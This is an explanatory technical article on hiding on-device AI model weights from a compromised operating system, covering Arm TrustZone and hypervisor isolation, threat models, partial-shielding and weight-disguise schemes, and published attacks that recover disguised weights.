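# Hiding an On-Device AI Model from an Untrusted Operating System by Separating Control and Data Planes

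## What the operating system sees and how hardware can block it

An on-device AI model runs on the user's own phone or computer instead of in a data centre. This keeps private messages and photographs off the network and avoids the round trip to a server. It also means the company that trained the model must put a complete copy on every customer's device. The valuable part of that copy is the weights, the billions of numbers produced by training, which sometimes costs millions of dollars. Anyone who extracts the weights can run the model, sell it or build on it.

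Someone who controls a phone's operating system can usually extract an AI model stored on it easily. The owner may have jailbroken the phone, or a malicious app may have exploited a flaw in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which manages memory and devices for every app. *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Linux, the kernel Android uses, has 40 million lines of code and 9,756 publicly reported vulnerabilities. Developers patched most of these long ago, but the figures make it hard to argue that any particular kernel has no flaws left. One family of designs therefore treats the entire operating system as untrusted. The operating system still runs the phone, but hardware or a small piece of more privileged software blocks its access to the model.

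### One request on an unprotected phone

Suppose a user asks an assistant app to summarise a long conversation. The app runs Llama-3-8B, a language model that researchers often use as a stand-in for a secret one. Its roughly eight billion weights take up about 8 GB at one byte each.

The weights are stored as a file in flash storage. The app cannot read flash directly, so it calls the kernel, whose file system and storage driver fetch the bytes. In *TZ-LLM*, a system for protecting language models on Arm chips, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured a read speed of about 2 GB a second on their test board. At that speed, loading the weights takes about four seconds. Every byte passes through the kernel, so a compromised kernel could save a second copy without the app noticing.

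Encrypting the file protects the model only in storage, because the app has to decrypt the weights into main memory before it can compute with them, and the kernel can read all of main memory. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which most mobile apps left their models unprotected and the rest encrypted only the file. *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting attack, in which the attacker waits until the model is running and dumps it from memory.

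A hostile kernel can also reach the model through the accelerator. Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, and many phone chips have a neural processing unit (NPU) built for it. The NPU reads the weights directly from main memory, at addresses that a kernel driver supplies. A hostile kernel can submit its own job that copies the model's memory to a location an attacker's app can read. It could do the same with any other device on the chip that can read memory by itself.

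Leaving the NPU out and running the model on the main processor makes it much slower. On a development board, Wu and colleagues measured the time to compute the first token of an answer to a 128-token prompt as 1.94 seconds with the NPU and 30.06 seconds without it. (A token is a word or a fragment of one.) A retail phone would give different numbers, but the fifteenfold gap is large enough that the NPU would probably still be much faster.

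A language model handles the request in two phases. In the first, prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. The user's wait during prefill, plus any time spent loading the model, is called the time to first token (TTFT). In the second, decoding, the model produces the rest of the answer one token at a time. Wang and colleagues found that the NPU sped up prefill 12.5 times for Llama-3-8B but decoding only 1.3 times, because work on a single token leaves most of the NPU idle.

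Running the model produces two kinds of temporary data. Activations are the intermediate results that each layer passes to the next. The KV cache stores the attention mechanism's "keys" and "values" for every token so far, so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. The activations fit in buffers of fixed size. The KV cache starts at the size of the prompt, grows throughout decoding, and is discarded when the answer is complete. Both are small compared with the weights. In a test with a 512-token prompt, Wang and colleagues needed 8.4 GB of memory, of which the weights took about 8 GB. They still protect the temporary data because it reflects what the user typed and may help an attacker reconstruct the model.

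Each layer of the model uses only its own weights, and software can work out the order of the layers in advance. The model can therefore start before all 8 GB of weights are in memory.

### How a driver runs an accelerator

A driver is the kernel software that operates a particular device. An NPU has control registers, small storage cells whose contents control its operation, including where it finds a job and when it starts. The chip gives these registers addresses, as if they were memory, and the driver controls the NPU by reading and writing at those addresses. This method, called memory-mapped input/output (MMIO), carries short commands, while bulk data moves by direct memory access (DMA), in which the NPU fetches weights from main memory and writes results back without involving the CPU.

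Wang and colleagues traced what a driver does for a single job on a Rockchip NPU. The driver first prepares input and output buffers in memory, along with a list of register commands that is effectively the job's program. It then writes to the MMIO registers to give the NPU the locations of the buffers and command list and to start the job. When the NPU finishes, it raises an interrupt, a signal that makes the processor pause its current work and run the driver's completion routine.

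The driver also fills in a page table for the job, and several of the barriers described below consist of editing page tables. Software on a modern processor almost always uses virtual addresses, and the processor looks each one up in a page table to find the physical location in memory. The table maps memory in blocks called pages, commonly 4 KB each, and software cannot reach a page that has no entry in its table. The kernel writes the tables for all apps, which lets it keep one app out of another's memory but also means that an ordinary app cannot hide data from the kernel.

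### Privilege levels

What can restrain a kernel, then, has to sit above it or outside its reach. Arm processors, which nearly all phones use, have four levels of privilege. The guide to them in Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2022) calls them exception levels and gives their usual occupants:

- EL0 runs apps.
- EL1 runs the operating system's kernel.
- EL2 runs a hypervisor, software that can host whole operating systems as virtual machines.
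- EL3 runs firmware and the secure monitor, which has a special part in TrustZone.

Standard software follows this assignment by convention, but the ranking of the levels is built into the hardware. In normal operation, software can move up a level only through an exception, which diverts the processor to code that the higher level installed beforehand. A higher level can also change the registers that control a lower one, but a lower level cannot do the same to a higher one. A kernel at EL1 therefore has complete control over apps but none over a properly configured hypervisor or monitor.

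### TrustZone

TrustZone, Arm's older way to block the operating system, has been in phones for years. It divides the chip into a normal world, which runs the ordinary operating system and its apps, and a secure world, which runs a much smaller operating system and a few trusted applications. Research papers often call the software environments in these two worlds the rich execution environment (REE) and the trusted execution environment (TEE). In a TrustZone design, the secure world is the protected side, meaning the isolated environment that holds the decrypted model. Other designs use a protected virtual machine or a realm, which are both virtual machines that the main operating system cannot read.

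The division depends on a mark that labels every memory access as secure or non-secure. The TrustZone guide in Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2020) suggests thinking of this mark as an extra address bit. Software in the secure world can make both kinds of access, but software in the normal world can make only non-secure ones, whatever its kernel writes into the page tables. Hardware elsewhere on the chip checks the mark and allows or refuses the access.

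The TrustZone address space controller (TZASC) checks accesses to main memory. Secure software gives it a list of regions, and it blocks non-secure accesses to the secure ones. On the chip that Wang and colleagues studied, it can protect eight regions, each a contiguous stretch of physical memory. Other designs have similarly low limits (Arm says its TZC-400 supports up to nine regions). These limits suited the cryptographic keys and fingerprint data for which manufacturers first used TrustZone, but they make it hard to protect 8 GB of weights on a phone whose free memory is scattered in small pieces. The TZASC also checks DMA, so only devices that secure software has approved can read a protected region.

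The TrustZone protection controller (TZPC) restricts access to device registers, as the TZASC does for memory. Once secure software marks a device as secure, the normal world can no longer reach its MMIO registers and so cannot give it commands. Manufacturers normally leave the NPU non-secure because ordinary apps use it to recognise objects and retouch photographs.

Interrupts need protection too. If the NPU's completion interrupt went to the untrusted operating system, the protected side would have to rely on that system to report that a job had ended. The chip's generic interrupt controller (GIC) can instead send interrupts from chosen devices to the secure world, and only secure software can change which devices are chosen.

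To request a service from the secure world, a normal-world kernel executes an instruction called *smc*, for secure monitor call. Apps at EL0 cannot use it and must go through their kernel. The instruction raises an exception to EL3, where the secure monitor runs. Because the worlds share most of the processor's registers, the monitor saves the normal world's register contents, switches the security state, and restores the secure world's contents before the secure operating system runs. The return to the normal world also goes through the monitor. Each crossing takes some time, and a design that crosses for every NPU job will cross very often.

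### Stage-2 page tables and the IOMMU

A hypervisor can also block the kernel from reading memory, without a secure world. The kernel's page tables normally give physical addresses. When a hypervisor is active at EL2, they give only intermediate addresses, which the processor translates into physical ones using a second table, the stage-2 page table. The kernel cannot access this table. If the hypervisor deletes the entry for a page, any attempt by the kernel to read that page fails and hands control to the hypervisor, as Arm's virtualization guide (2019) explains.

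FlexServe hides a model this way by running the phone's ordinary operating system under a small hypervisor, which removes the stage-2 entry for every page that holds weights. Device registers also have addresses, so the hypervisor stops the kernel from commanding the NPU by removing the entries for its MMIO region. Stage-2 tables give finer control than the TZASC because they can hide any set of pages, wherever they are in memory, while the TZASC can protect only a few contiguous regions.

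Stage-2 tables govern memory accesses by the processor but not DMA, so a kernel that cannot read a hidden page could still direct a device to read it. Chips prevent this with an input/output memory management unit (IOMMU), which Arm calls the SMMU. It sits between devices and memory and translates each DMA address through its own page tables. The SMMU volume of Arm's *Learn the Architecture* (2023) describes how the unit distinguishes devices by an identifier on each request, which allows the NPU and the camera to have separate tables. A hypervisor can then give the NPU access to the weights and block every other device.

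The IOMMU checks traffic coming from a device, but not commands sent to it. A design that relies on a hypervisor therefore needs both tables, one to stop the kernel from commanding the NPU and one to limit what devices can fetch. It also has to protect the IOMMU's own MMIO registers, because a kernel that switched the IOMMU off could let DMA pass through with its addresses unchanged. FlexServe's hypervisor hides those registers from the kernel too, and inspects each change the kernel tries to make to them.

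| What needs guarding | With TrustZone | With a hypervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, against the processor | TZASC | Stage-2 page table |
| Memory, against DMA | TZASC | IOMMU |
| The NPU's registers | TZPC | Stage-2 page table |
| The NPU's interrupts | GIC, set by secure software | Hypervisor forwards them to the right virtual machine |

Designs can mix the columns. FlexServe runs its model in the secure world but hides most of the model's memory with stage-2 tables.

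### Control plane and data plane

A designer could use these parts to permanently take the NPU and several gigabytes of memory away from the operating system, but ordinary apps would then lose both. The alternative is to let the operating system keep managing the hardware without access to its contents. The terms for this division, control plane and data plane, come from networking.

A network router does two jobs. Its control plane exchanges messages with neighbouring routers, works out the best routes and writes them into a table. Its data plane looks up each arriving packet's destination in that table and sends the packet out through the right port. The control plane is complicated, but it runs only now and then and doesn't have to touch the packets. The data plane, which does, is simple and runs millions of times a second.

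An NPU's control plane consists of configuring the device at start-up, setting its power and clock speed, and deciding whose job runs next. None of this requires access to the model's contents. The data plane does touch the model. It consists of preparing each job's memory, launching the job through the MMIO registers, and handling the interrupt when it completes. Wang and colleagues observe that these three steps form a small, self-contained unit, and they move only that part of the driver into the secure world. Wu and colleagues make a similar split for memory as well, separating permission to *access* a resource from permission to *manage* it. The operating system can then decide how many pages the model gets and ask for some of them back, but it cannot read any of them.

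A router's data plane follows the table it receives, so anyone who corrupts the control plane can send packets anywhere. A protected data plane differs in an important way. Its control plane is in the attacker's hands from the start, so it must check every instruction that could expose the model. It doesn't need to check instructions that can only slow the model down or stop it.

### The trusted computing base and the Iago attack

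Dividing the work this way mainly reduces how much a model's owner has to trust. The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the model to stay secret. In TZ-LLM, it consists of the TrustZone hardware, the secure monitor, the secure world's operating system, the NPU, the small NPU driver and the program that runs the model. The ordinary operating system, its full NPU driver and all its apps are outside the TCB.

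The secure operating system that Wang and colleagues started from has 17,000 lines of code, compared with 40 million in Linux. They estimate that the ordinary NPU driver, with the parts of Linux it depends on, would have added more than 60,000 lines, whereas their data-plane driver has about 1,000. Line counts are a rough guide to risk, though, and these figures leave out *llama.cpp*, the general-purpose inference program that runs the model and is also part of the TCB.

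Moon and colleagues distinguish two levels of trusted computing base (TCB). The platform-level TCB enforces the isolation; in ASGARD it is the secure monitor and a small hypervisor. The application-level TCB also includes everything inside the isolated environment that could leak the model, which in ASGARD means a cut-down Linux kernel. They must also trust the secure world, even though their model runs outside it, because privileged software there can read all normal memory on the chips they target.

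Even when the hardware barriers hold, a small trusted computing base (TCB) must still communicate with the untrusted operating system, and that communication is the remaining weak point. *Iago Attacks* (Checkoway and Shacham, 2013) showed that a malicious kernel can defeat a protected program without touching its memory, by returning false answers to the program's requests.

For example, a protected program might ask the kernel for 1,024 bytes of fresh memory and then read a file into them. The kernel should return the address of an unused area, but a malicious kernel can return an address inside the program's own stack, where the program stores the return address that determines which instruction runs after the current function ends. When the program reads the file into that location, it overwrites the return address with data the attacker chose, and then runs whatever code the attacker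 wants. The memory protections work as intended but don't prevent this, because the program itself does the writing.

Leaving the control plane with the operating system creates openings for attack. TZ-LLM lists four: the operating system supplies new memory, schedules NPU jobs, loads the model file and schedules the processor's threads. Each needs its own check. For memory, the secure world accepts a new block only if its address directly follows the previous block.

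## Deciding who the attacker is and what must stay hidden

Checking memory addresses is useful only if someone might supply a false one. Designers address such questions in a threat model, which lists what they want to protect, who they expect to attack it, which parts of the system they trust, and which attacks they will not try to stop. TZ-LLM, FlexServe and ASGARD rely on similar hardware but have different threat models, so a company choosing among them would get different security guarantees.

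### The assets

The weights are the obvious asset. Moon and colleagues say the weights need protection while the model travels from the company's server, while it sits in storage and while it runs. An attacker can steal them if any one of these stages is unprotected. Weights can also reveal information about their training data, so a leak may harm the people in that data as well as the company.

The model's architecture, meaning the kinds of layers it has and how they connect, is less valuable, but it helps anyone who wants to build an imitation. *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences on phones (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), includes it among the things a design should keep confidential. Moon and colleagues accept a partial leak of the architecture in ASGARD, where the untrusted operating system delivers the NPU's interrupts and can count them to learn how often the model uses an operation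 that the NPU cannot perform.

Prompts and answers belong to the user. The company also has reason to protect the answers, because someone who collects enough of them can train a copy of its model. ASGARD therefore returns only the final result, such as a label, without the model's confidence scores.

A design can promise confidentiality, integrity, or both. Integrity means that nobody has altered the model or its results. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) overwrote 16 bytes, or four weights, of a model on a jailbroken virtual iPhone. The model helps iOS decide whether to group events or show the most recent one, and the change reversed its answer on seven of their eight test inputs. The attack exposed no secret, so a design that promises only confidentiality does not have to prevent it.

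### The attackers

A malicious app must exploit a flaw in the kernel before it can reach another app's model. A remote attacker who has gained kernel rights on a stranger's phone can read everything the ordinary operating system can read. Agyemang and colleagues distinguish two levels of privileged access. An attacker with administrator access to a stock iPhone can read every system model but cannot change the sealed system files. An attacker who also controls the phone's start-up can change those files too.

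The device's owner has more freedom than either, and can pick a phone with a known flaw, jailbreak it, attach debugging tools and retry as often as necessary. Someone with laboratory tools, who might read the memory chips directly or measure power consumption, usually has the device in hand too.

A thief who wants weights can also steal them most easily from a device they own. Huang and colleagues observe that attackers can feasibly watch a model run on their own device, but that assuming they can do so on someone else's is a much stronger assumption. A company usually ships the same weights to every customer, so the thief gains nothing by breaking into a stranger's phone. An attacker who wants someone's private messages has to break into that person's phone, because the messages are only there.

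### How easily people can take models from apps

In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) took the position of such an owner. They collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores and searched them for machine-learning libraries and model files. They tested whether each file was encrypted by measuring its entropy, a score for how random its bytes look. Encrypted data scores very close to the maximum of 8. Of the 1,468 apps with models on the device, 602 (41%) had no encrypted models, so anyone could copy their models by unpacking the app.

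The researchers then tried to extract encrypted models by running apps on their own phones with Frida, a common tool for injecting code. By default, they copied large blocks of memory just as the app released them, after it had already decrypted the model. They chose 82 apps, triggered the machine-learning feature in 29 and extracted models from 18 of those. Many developers license the same models, so the 18 successes affected 347 apps. The sample was small and favoured popular models, so the 62% success rate may not hold for apps in general. But the method required no great skill. Sun and colleagues contacted 12 companies. Five replied, and two of them said they had no practical way to protect their models.

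Those figures are more than six years old. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis et al., 2026) reviews later work, including a 2024 study that extracted 16,500 models from about 210,000 Android apps. It also describes DeMistify, a tool that let outsiders reuse the models in 1,250 of 1,511 apps by finding the code each app needs to run its model and generating a script to operate that code. A hardware barrier would not by itself prevent this reuse, because a hidden model still answers requests that arrive through the ordinary operating system.

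The 2024 study found that techniques for extracting models from memory or through side channels often failed on real apps. Huang and colleagues call theft "far from trivial" when developers use their own encryption and model formats. These measures probably slow a thief down, but they leave the decrypted model in memory exposed.

In the most recent count, which covers Apple's own models, Agyemang and colleagues gathered 1,137 model files from six Apple system images and two devices and found readable weights in 368. Most of the files came from system images that anyone can download, so a thief would not need a phone to get them. The models do small jobs such as filtering text messages and predicting battery charging, and many of the files are duplicated across the iPhone, iPad and Apple TV. The readable weights total about 370 MB, far less than one large language model, and Apple may not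 consider them worth hiding.

All these studies measured exposure, not theft. The nearest thing to evidence of misuse is Sun and colleagues' finding of 60 cases in which apps from different companies used the same model licence. Twelve companies shared one of those licences.

### Three threat models side by side

The table sets out what Wang and colleagues promise for TZ-LLM, Wu and colleagues for FlexServe, and Moon and colleagues for ASGARD.

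| | TZ-LLM | FlexServe | ASGARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected attacker | A curious user or malicious app that takes over the operating system | Anyone who gains kernel rights after start-up | Anyone who controls the ordinary operating system |
| Protects | Secrecy of weights, activations and KV cache | Secrecy and integrity of weights, prompts and answers | Secrecy of the model in transit, in storage and in use |
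| Trusts | TrustZone, secure monitor, NPU, secure operating system, small NPU driver, inference program | Secure-world components and a small monitor at EL2 and EL3 | Hypervisor, secure monitor, secure world, software inside the protected virtual machine |
| Needs at start-up | Secure boot of the trusted parts | An honest kernel | A verified kernel image and a locked phone |
| Excludes | Physical, side-channel, cryptographic and denial-of-service attacks | Physical, side-channel and denial-of-service attacks | Physical and side-channel attacks |

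Wang and colleagues are the most explicit that the device's owner may be the attacker. They describe the danger as leakage to end users and point out that people jailbreak their phones. They also distrust the other applications and devices in the secure world, while Wu and colleagues trust everything there. Moon and colleagues define the attacker as privileged software on the untrusted side, which covers both malware and an owner with administrator access.

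FlexServe assumes that the kernel is uncompromised at start-up, relying on secure boot, in which each piece of start-up software checks the signature of the next before running it. This assumption is reasonable if the attacker is malware that exploits a bug later, but less so if the attacker is the phone's owner, because some owners can replace the kernel before the phone starts. ASGARD also depends on a trustworthy start, because its hypervisor comes in the same file as the ordinary Linux kernel. Its protected virtual machine starts only if the manufacturer's lock, which normally restricts the phone to approved system software, is still on.

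FlexServe's guarantees to users are the broadest, but it fully protects prompts and answers only when the program that sends the request also runs in the secure world. An ordinary chat app runs in the normal world, where a hostile kernel can read the prompt before the model receives it and change the answer before the user sees it. FlexServe signs a record containing hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the request and the response, which another device can use to confirm that the answer is genuine. On the compromised phone itself, however, the kernel can modify the app so that it skips this check.

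### Physical attacks by the owner

All three designs exclude physical attacks from their threat models, even though a phone's owner can take their time opening it. TZ-LLM excludes them because TrustZone does not encrypt memory, and someone who can read the memory chips directly can therefore read the weights. Wang and colleagues leave the problem to future hardware. Moon and colleagues expect the memory encryption in Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture to stop this kind of attack.

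Excluding laboratory attacks seems reasonable for the user's own data, because an attacker would have to get hold of each victim's phone. The exclusion is much harder to justify for model weights. Few people have the skills for such an attack, but one who extracted the weights from a single phone could distribute the model as an ordinary file.

The designs still offer some protection against a device's owner. Sun and colleagues needed little more than a phone and widely used software, and a working barrier would stop that attack. The remaining attackers would be those with equipment and a strong motive, so the model's value matters. Sun and colleagues reported that a face-recognition licence for offline use cost $50,000 to $200,000 a year. They estimated that a thief would save about $772,000 by not developing a model, but this figure is rough because nearly all of it is a year's pay for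 five engineers. A company can reasonably exclude physical attacks if it claims only that software alone will not extract the model. It should not tell its investors that a well-funded competitor could never get the weights.

A company that expects its model to leak eventually can add a watermark, a hidden pattern that helps it show later that a copied model is its own. *THEMIS* (2025) proposes this for models already on customers' devices. A watermark makes it riskier to sell a copy openly, but it doesn't prevent copying.

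### The case for and against hiding a model from its owner

If the attacker is malware, the company and the phone's owner both want to stop it, but if the attacker is the owner, the company is using the owner's hardware to hide something from them.

Hiding a model serves the company's commercial interest, but some models also protect other people. Sun and colleagues found 872 apps with liveness detection, which checks that the camera is looking at a real person, and some loan apps use face recognition to confirm a borrower's identity. Someone who can read such a model can calculate inputs that fool it. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe an experiment on real phone models in which attacks with access to a reconstructed model succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 10% for ordinary attacks without it. A different attack, which trained a substitute model from an app's answers, had an average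 success rate of 67% across ten real apps. Secrecy therefore probably helps, but by less than the first comparison suggests.

Owners may also benefit indirectly. A company that cannot protect its model on a phone might keep it on a server, and owners would then have to send their messages there.

However, hiding a model prevents owners from examining software that reads their messages. Agyemang and colleagues found that Apple's text-message filters labelled eight or nine out of ten test phishing messages "Transactional". Outsiders could discover that about a hidden model too, if they could send it messages and record the labels. But the researchers also read the files that ship with the US-English filter, and found that it treats any message scoring below 0.85 as a promotion as transactional, with no separate rules to catch mistakes. In another test, the main Brazilian Portuguese filter classified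 55% of 20 messages correctly and the Indian English one 100%. The two filters' files differed in a single setting for how the model represents text. Hiding the models would have concealed these likely explanations. Outside auditors could examine the weights under contract, but the owner would then have to trust the auditors.

Hidden code can also put the owner at risk. The secure world on ASGARD's chips can read ordinary memory, so a flaw in its code could expose the owner's data, and the owner may have no way to look for that flaw. ASGARD also requires the phone to stay locked, so an owner who unlocks it to install another operating system loses the use of the model. This gives the company some influence over what else the owner runs.

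The owner can still stop the model at any time, because none of the three designs guarantees that it will keep running. The ordinary operating system can withhold memory or the NPU from it. Leaving out denial-of-service attacks looks like a security gap, but it also preserves this important power for the owner.

The case for hiding a model is strongest for models that were expensive to train or that protect third parties, and weakest for models that make decisions about the device's owner, such as which messages to filter, because the owner then has the best reason to inspect them.

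### When hiding the weights is pointless

Some weights are already public, including those of Llama, Phi-4, Qwen3 and Gemma, which Wu and colleagues list among the small models that vendors have released for phones. An app that ships one of these models unchanged has no secret weights to protect. Its developer might still want to keep conversations private or prevent tampering, but should then choose a design that provides those protections. A developer who has trained a public model further does have modified weights to hide, though a thief can download the original model.

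Hiding one copy of a model is also pointless if another copy is readable. Sun and colleagues found the same encrypted liveness-detection model in 81 apps, so a leak from any one app would expose it for all of them. Agyemang and colleagues found that 51 of the 100 compiled models on Apple TV were byte-for-byte identical to copies in Apple's other systems. To keep a model secret, a company has to protect it on every device that receives it, or send a less valuable model to the older devices that lack the barrier.

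## Protecting the whole model or only part of it

A company that hides its model on every device must decide how much of the model to hide. Running all of it on the protected side is safest, but for years this was very slow, because the secure world on most phones had no accelerator and, as Moon and colleagues note, typically only 10 to 32 MB of memory. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) cites slowdowns of up to 50 times. Many designers therefore protected only a small part of the model and left the rest with the untrusted operating system, which could use its accelerator for most of the arithmetic.

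Protecting only part of a model works only if the exposed part is of little use to a thief. Researchers compare against a black-box attack, in which the thief trains a copy on the answers of a fully hidden model. Partial protection succeeds if the exposed part doesn't help the thief build a better copy than a black-box attack would.

### Shielding some of the layers

DarkneTZ (2020) runs the layers nearest the model's output in the secure world and leaves the earlier layers readable. Other schemes hide the first layers, a random selection of layers, or the weights with the largest values.

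Zhang and colleagues attacked one scheme of each kind, using three image-recognition networks and four image datasets. Their attacker downloads a public model with the same architecture and replaces the corresponding layers with those the scheme exposes. The attacker then trains this hybrid on the hidden model's outputs, using fewer queries than 1% of the number of examples in the original training set.

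In one test, the network ResNet18 sorted small photographs into ten classes. The black-box copy was right 19.88% of the time, compared with 87.55% for the copy built from DarkneTZ's exposed layers and 95.91% for a copy of the unprotected model. The table gives averages over all twelve combinations of network and image set for DarkneTZ and some of the schemes described below.

| Scheme | What stays on the protected side | Accuracy of the stolen copy (black-box copy = 1) |
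|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | 4.28 |
| ShadowNet | Non-linear steps, and the key to the disguised weights | 4.28 |
| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 3.92 |
| SOTER | A random 20% of layers | 3.76 |
| TEESlice | Small private additions to a public model | 1.23 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to companies training the model first and dividing it afterwards. Training on private data changes every layer, so every exposed layer contains some of what the company wanted to hide. Hiding more layers often isn't enough. When the researchers moved layers into the protected environment one after another, starting from the output, eight of the twelve cases reached the black-box level only once the whole network was inside.

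The same approach did much better against membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular picture was in the training data. On average, hiding the layers that do about 17% of the computation was enough. DarkneTZ's method may therefore suit a company that worries about its training data but not its weights.

### Disguising the weights

A neural network alternates between linear layers and short non-linear steps. The linear layers are matrix multiplications and contain nearly all the weights. ShadowNet (2023) disguises these weights and runs the linear layers on the ordinary accelerator. The protected side removes the disguise from the results and runs the non-linear steps.

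Suppose a layer has the weight matrix W below and the input x = (2, 1). The correct output is xW = (10, 4, 5). Before releasing W, the protected side multiplies the three columns of W by secret factors of 2, 4 and 3, in that order. It then moves the third column to the front, which gives W′.

```
W  =  3  1  0        W′ =   0  6  4
      4  2  5              15  8  8
```

The accelerator computes xW′ = (15, 20, 16). The protected side puts these numbers back in their original order, (20, 16, 15), and divides them by 2, 4 and 3 to get (10, 4, 5). Here W′ = WDΠ, where D contains the scale factors and Π is the permutation. The protected side recovers xW by multiplying xW′ by Π⁻¹ and then D⁻¹.

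The saving comes from how little the protected side has to compute. For a layer 768 values wide, a common size in small language models, the accelerator does about 590,000 multiplications per token, while the protected side does only 768 divisions. ShadowNet also adds masks to the weights and the input, but its security depends largely on the scaling and permutation.

### How a public model undoes the disguise

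Most companies fine-tune a public model rather than train one from scratch. Fine-tuning means training the model further on their own data, and it usually changes the weights only slightly. An attacker can often identify the public model and download it.

Suppose the first column above is (3, 4) in the private model and (3.1, 3.9) in the public one. The attacker sees the disguised columns (0, 15), (6, 8) and (4, 8) and compares their directions with the public column's. Scaling changes a column's length but not its direction, and permutation changes only its position, so (6, 8) still points in almost the same direction as (3.1, 3.9). This match reveals the column's original position, and the ratio of the two lengths, about 2.01, gives an estimate of the scale factor. Dividing (6, 8) by that ratio gives roughly (2.99, 3.99), which is closer to the private weights than the public column was.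 Real columns have hundreds of entries, which makes unrelated columns nearly perpendicular and wrong matches easy to reject.

Zhang and colleagues recovered 95% of ShadowNet's disguised weights using a public model. In *Game of Arrows*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) developed direction matching into a general attack, ArrowMatch, and tested it against five disguises on models that included the older language models BERT and GPT-2. Their copies were 1.67 times as accurate as black-box copies, while copies of unprotected models were 1.70 times as accurate.

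### Attempts to repair the disguise

TSQP (2025) made it possible to disguise quantized models. Phones usually quantize weights, storing them as small whole numbers plus scale factors that convert them back, which saves a lot of memory. Wang and colleagues note in the TZ-LLM paper that earlier disguises were incompatible with quantization. TSQP retrains the model in quantized form, keeps the scale factors secret, and trains the exposed numbers to be harder to match with the originals. However, its secret is still a scaling, which leaves directions intact.

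Wang, Dong and colleagues proposed their own repair, ArrowCloak, which changes the columns' directions by adding a different multiple of one secret vector to each column. A year later, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues broke it in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026). Because every column contains some of the same vector, a standard matrix decomposition can find that shared direction and remove it. The attack matched at least 99.92% of the columns without querying the model, and the rebuilt classifiers agreed with the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs.

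ArrowCloak came with an argument that breaking it was as hard as solving Learning with Errors, a problem cryptographers believe to be intractable. Liu and colleagues point out that the argument ran in the wrong direction. It rewrote ArrowCloak to look like Learning with Errors, but did not show that someone who broke ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors.

Xiong (2025), in *LoRO*, used a mask built from two thin matrices, which the protected side can subtract with little computation. Inference took 1.49 times as long as without protection, compared with 112 times for a model run entirely on the protected side. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, then broke TSQP, LoRO and ArrowCloak with a single attack. Across ten combinations of model and task, the stolen copies averaged between 90.3% and 90.6%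 accuracy, compared with 91.1% with no protection and 62.5% for a black-box attack.

LoRO and ArrowCloak regularly change their secrets, which helps the attacker because each change provides another disguised version of the same weights to compare. Zhou and colleagues tested the matrix disguises without TSQP's retraining, which may add some resistance.

These attacks all start from a public model. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, describe one that doesn't, so it can also threaten a company that trained its own model from scratch. Some schemes add random noise to a layer's input before sending it to the accelerator, then subtract the noise's effect from the result. Computing that effect for fresh noise takes as much work as the multiplication being offloaded, so designers prepare a few noise vectors in advance and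 combine them in random proportions. Every combination lies in the same small subspace, which an attacker can identify after watching enough requests. Saini and colleagues recovered one layer's secrets from a Llama-3-8B model in about six minutes. They also used the shared subspace to evade TSQP's check for tampered results.

*Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) disguises the whole model more thoroughly. It multiplies each weight matrix by random matrices on both sides, which mixes its rows and columns, and it disguises the non-linear steps too. The accelerator can then run the network from start to finish. The protected side only disguises the input and restores the output, so each request needs two exchanges, however many layers the model has. On models from ResNet-18 to GPT-2, inference took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as without protection, but was eight to nine times faster than running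 the whole model on the protected side without an accelerator.

Amulet comes with a proof that the disguised weights reveal nothing about the originals, and mixing columns removes the weakness that ArrowMatch exploits. Zhou and colleagues proposed a repair that also mixes rows and columns, and it limited their attack to the black-box level on average. But they tested the repair only against that attack, which they had built for the older schemes, and they did not test Amulet. Given how ArrowCloak's security argument fared, a company should probably wait for outsiders to attack Amulet before trusting it with an expensive model.

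### Retraining so that nothing private leaves

TEESlice, which Zhang and colleagues designed after their attacks, divides the model before training it, reversing the usual order. It starts with a public model, called the backbone, and leaves its weights unchanged. It attaches small pieces, called slices, and trains only those on the private data. The slices and the non-linear steps run on the protected side, while the accelerator can handle the backbone's linear layers because their weights are already public.

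The slices have to be small enough for the protected side to run them quickly. TEESlice starts with many slices, then repeatedly removes the least important ones and retrains the rest, as long as accuracy stays within 1% of the original model's. In the final models, the protected side did about 5% of the computation on average.

The data passing between the slices and the backbone could also reveal the slices, so the protected side adds a random mask r to each input h. Because a linear layer g satisfies g(h + r) = g(h) + g(r), the protected side can recover g(h) by subtracting g(r) from the accelerator's output. TEESlice computes g(r) in advance, so an implementation could reuse a few masks, but it might then have the flaw that Saini and colleagues found. Using a new mask for every request avoids this flaw but requires more precomputation and storage.

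Copies stolen from TEESlice were 1.23 times as accurate as black-box copies, a far lower ratio than for the other schemes in the table. On a desktop computer with Intel's SGX, a protected environment for PC processors, ResNet18 processed 47 to 65 pictures a second with TEESlice, compared with 8 when it ran entirely inside SGX and 289 without protection.

In the TZ-LLM paper, Wang and colleagues object that TEESlice requires changes to the model and leaves some of its weights outside the TEE. Having to change the model is a serious problem for a company that has already finished one. Leaving weights exposed matters less if secrecy is the only goal, because those weights were never secret.

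### The cost of going back and forth

Partial protection was meant to save time, but most of these schemes switch between the protected and unprotected sides at every layer. Moon and colleagues measured the overhead on a Rockchip board using MobileNetV1, a small image-recognition network. They compared ASGARD, which runs the whole model in a protected virtual machine with direct access to the NPU, to their own simulation of ShadowNet.

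ASGARD was 4.33 times as fast as ShadowNet. It was still 1.43 times as fast when the researchers removed ShadowNet's data disguise and left only the trips back and forth. Disguising and restoring data therefore took about two-thirds of ShadowNet's time. ASGARD took 2% longer than the unprotected model.

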